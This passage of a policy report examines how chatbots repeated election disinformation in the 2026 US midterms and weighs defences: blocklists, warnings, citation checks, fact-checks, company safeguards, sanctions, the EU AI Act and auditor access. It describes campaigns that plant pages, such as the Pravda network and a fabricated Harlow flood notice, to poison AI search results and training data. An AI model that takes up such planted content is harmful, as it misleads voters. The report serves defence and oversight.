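People also disagree about which sites should be on a list. GDI's main product is a list of news sites it considers high risk, which advertisers use to decide where to place their ads. The encyclopedia entry *Global Disinformation Index* notes allegations that GDI is politically biased. The US government used an immigration policy to ban its chief executive, Clare Melford, from the country, and by July 2026 a federal court had stayed that policy, according to GDI. A chatbot company that adopts anyone's ratings will be drawn into such disputes.

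Excluding a site also removes its accurate reporting and legitimate opinions. The Latvian researchers judged that the Russian-language outlet bb.lv follows Kremlin narratives, but it also covers local news for people who may have few other sources in their language. GDI itself argues that citing even a sanctioned site is acceptable if the answer names the source and puts its claims in context.

Blocklists can make data voids worse if they remove reliable outlets. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) describes trying to open various sites in September 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool would not open pages from the BBC and The Economist after checking their addresses against what Anthropic calls a safety blocklist, and its search function rejected The Guardian. Anthropic doesn't publish the criteria for the list. CNN's server blocked Claude but accepted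 an ordinary request for the same page. These were one person's informal tests of a single tool, so they don't show what most Claude users get. Still, propagandists rarely block crawlers, so a chatbot that can't read the BBC has less material to contradict them with.

EU DisinfoLab summarises a German study that put 675 queries to five AI services. ChatGPT and Perplexity mainly used journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's summaries relied more on government and civil society sources. Claude also cited the Pravda network several times, so a company's blocklist can omit even the best-known sites that belong on it.

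### Warning the reader

In the Council on Foreign Relations article on the false accusation against James Talarico, Jessica Brandt argues that chatbots should say when information is limited or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. Models can already do this, but not reliably. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, some answers said there was no evidence of it, some attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a caveat, and some stated it as fact. A fixed rule outside the model would be more consistent. For example, a program could add a warning when every page in the results traces back to the same post or ministry.

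Where the warning appears also matters. In one Meta AI answer, the warning about a fake Le Point story came in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, the University of Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted they excuse an answer that has already repeated the falsehood several times.

A vague warning can do harm even when people read it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) describes a randomised experiment in which people judged political headlines with or without fact-checks from a language model. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. When the model was unsure about a false headline, people became more likely to believe it. The model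 is now old and the participants saw headlines, not chatbot answers, so the effect may be different today. Still, the result is a reason to prefer a specific warning, such as "only one anonymous account has made this claim", to a general statement of uncertainty.

Users can also ask a chatbot to check its answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots' answers usually improve when he asks them to go back over the evidence and sources. A voter who has no reason to doubt the first answer won't ask, but a developer could build this check in for questions about elections.

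### Waiting on breaking claims

A chatbot could also decline to summarise a new accusation until reliable outlets have covered it. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, an article about the Forum AI study, reports inaccuracies in 44% of answers about breaking news and 26% of those on long-standing subjects. This suggests that answers would become more accurate with time, although the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

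In 2024, Google applied a much broader version of this idea, restricting how Gemini and AI Overviews responded to election questions. That prevents many errors but also withholds correct polling dates. A narrower rule could apply only to accusations first made against candidates in the past two days. It would also delay true accusations, which might help a guilty candidate if the vote is the next day.

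Replacing an AI summary with ordinary links is a milder option. In NPR's test, summaries failed completely more often than the links beneath them, so hiding the summaries would probably have reduced complete failures. Microsoft's search engine no longer generates summaries for the failed queries NPR sent the company. That fixes those queries, but journalists can't test every question voters might ask.

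### Checking that a citation supports the answer

A developer can have a second model compare each factual statement in an answer with the page it cites, and remove any statement the page doesn't support. NPR describes research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that its overviews sometimes combine several pages.

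This check would probably have stopped AI Overview's answer about Talarico, which cited pages that did not mention the accusation. It would not stop the Harlow attacker, because the planted page does support the sentence about Thursday, November 5. Checking citations protects against a model's own mistakes, but only source ratings or better evidence protect against a false page that the model copies accurately.

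### Filling data voids

Fact-checkers and election officials can publish the better evidence without access to the chatbot. The working paper *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a result that matches Wack's finding about fact-checks in training data. It tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and collected 2,268 answers, 36 for each fabrication.

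The models rejected the fabrications in 81% of answers, repeated them in 3%, and left the matter unclear in 16%. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a story, they rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for stories without such a fact-check. These rates imply that only about 30% of the answers concerned stories that a certified organisation had checked, since

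0.30 × 93% + 0.70 × 76% ≈ 81%

The working paper reports that a single fact-check can move a model from hedging to outright rejection. But fact-checkers probably choose prominent stories that newspapers also cover, so some of the 17-point gap may come from that newspaper coverage.

The evidence that the effect works through training is weaker still. Models tended to echo the particular words of a correction if it had appeared before their training data ended, but this analysis was exploratory, according to the working paper. A stronger test would switch search off and compare a model trained just before a fact-check appeared with one trained just after. If the effect is real, an article written to inform people can also protect later models with no extra work from defenders, though not in time to counter a story invented two weeks before the vote.

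Fact-checks can help sooner through search, if the chatbot finds them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of models with web search. OpenAI's models improved moderately and often cited PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, while Google's models rarely found useful pages. Giving the models the most relevant summaries from a curated collection of PolitiFact articles helped far more. To help chatbots find its denial, the Harlow clerk's office should use the words that worried voters will type, including "flood" and "November 5".

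### What the companies promised for the midterms

In September 2026, Google promised American voters official information about polling places and deadlines. Richardson (2026), in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, said the company would draw on state and local governments and on Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects voting information, and would show live results from the Associated Press. Google also offered to check images and video for SynthID, its invisible watermark for AI-made media. According to *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Democracy Works, 2026), the non-profit's data went into AI Mode and AI Overviews first, and the Gemini app was to follow. Microsoft announced safeguards the same month and acknowledged that election information "changes quickly" and can lack essential context.

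By October 20, ChatGPT was also showing Democracy Works data with links to official sources, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic would add banners directing Claude's users to Democracy Works' voting site. Anthropic had also tested two Claude models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, and the models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

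Searching did not guarantee a correct answer. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner in October, after these announcements, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date. That test may have used newer Claude models than Anthropic's own test did. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish. On November 2, the day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and were also recommending candidates.

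These results don't show that the safeguards failed, because nobody tested the same questions with and without them. The answers may have been worse before the safeguards existed. In tests from the fall of 2025 and the following winter, the States United Democracy Center found that AI services directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

The measures Google announced covered voting information, results and AI-made images, but not answers about new claims against a candidate. Google could therefore have kept every promise and still repeated the Talarico accusation. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that AI services cited social media much less in October. This may have helped a little, though it is unclear whether the companies intended it as an election safeguard.

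Anthropic's updated usage policy also forbids using Claude to plant misleading content in the sources used for search results and AI answers, according to Southern (2026) in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. But a propagandist can write such pages with another model, or copy them from Russian state media as the Pravda network does.

### Sanctions and laws

The EU's sanctions on Tigerweb, the company behind the Pravda network, do not clearly stop a chatbot from quoting its sites, because quoting a page for free gives the company no money or economic resources. *Russian hybrid threats*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), explains that such sanctions freeze the target's assets and forbid EU citizens and companies to give it money or economic resources.

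A separate EU ban forbids operators to broadcast content from RT, Sputnik and other named outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast, including over the internet. This ban is more relevant to chatbots than the listing of Tigerweb because the Pravda sites republish RT's articles. It is unclear whether a chatbot's paraphrase or link counts as broadcasting. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue raised the same question in *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda*.

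Sanctions may do more against the people who plant text. In November 2026 the EU added the Social Design Agency, the firm that planned to "train" six AI platforms, and 24 of its staff to its sanctions list for operations against the EU itself. Martin (2026) notes in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the listing would also allow the EU to ban dealings in servers and network equipment.

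Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The article applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot isn't intended for that. The duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as elections. The wording about training data would not cover a planted page that a chatbot finds by search, though the article also mentions inputs designed to make a model err.

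General chatbots fall under a different part of the Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattack. These rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, don't require any particular defence against planted text.

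The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The European Commission has designated Google Search and Bing as such, so the duty plausibly covers the AI summaries in their results. It covers a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates that service too.

American laws deal mainly with the people who make or spread deceptive media. In Texas, for example, it has been a crime since 2019 to create a deepfake video intended to injure a candidate and have it published within 30 days of an election. That law could apply to whoever made the Talarico videos, though Texas might not be able to arrest them, but not to a chatbot that repeats the accusation in words. OpenAI supports two bills in Congress, neither of which would require a chatbot to give voters the right date. One would ban knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made material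 about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices.

### What outside auditors would need

Auditors would need logs from the company to tell whether a falsehood came from search. For each test question, the logs would have to include the searches the chatbot ran, the pages it received, the passages it passed to the model, and any pages a filter removed. Auditors could use their own test accounts, so nobody would have to reveal voters' conversations.

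For the training route, auditors would need to search the finished training data, after all the filtering, for the claim and close variants in other languages. They would also need the same model with search switched off. With these three kinds of access, they could interpret most cases as follows:

| Claim in the retrieved passages | Claim in the training data | Repeated with search off | Most likely source |
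|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Search |
| No | Yes | Yes | Training |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Either or both |
| No | No | Yes | A guess, or agreement with the question |

The third case needs another experiment, in which the auditor removes the planted passages from the search results and asks again. Even the second case isn't proof, since a model can guess a date that also happens to be in its training data. A version of the model saved before it was trained on the planted text would be a useful comparison.

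Existing laws provide only part of this access. The official template for the AI Act's training-data summary calls for large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. A Pravda site with 40,000 archived pages might well be large enough to appear, but the list wouldn't show which of its articles remained after filtering. Since October 2025, the Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. That data could include search logs, but not a separate chatbot's training data.

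Companies have a legitimate reason not to open these tools to everyone, because an attacker who could search the finished training data would learn which planted comments had got through the filters and could post more like them. Limiting access to approved auditors would avoid most of that risk. The company could also return only the number of matching documents, with their dates and web addresses, so that an auditor could search for a false polling date without receiving the whole collection.
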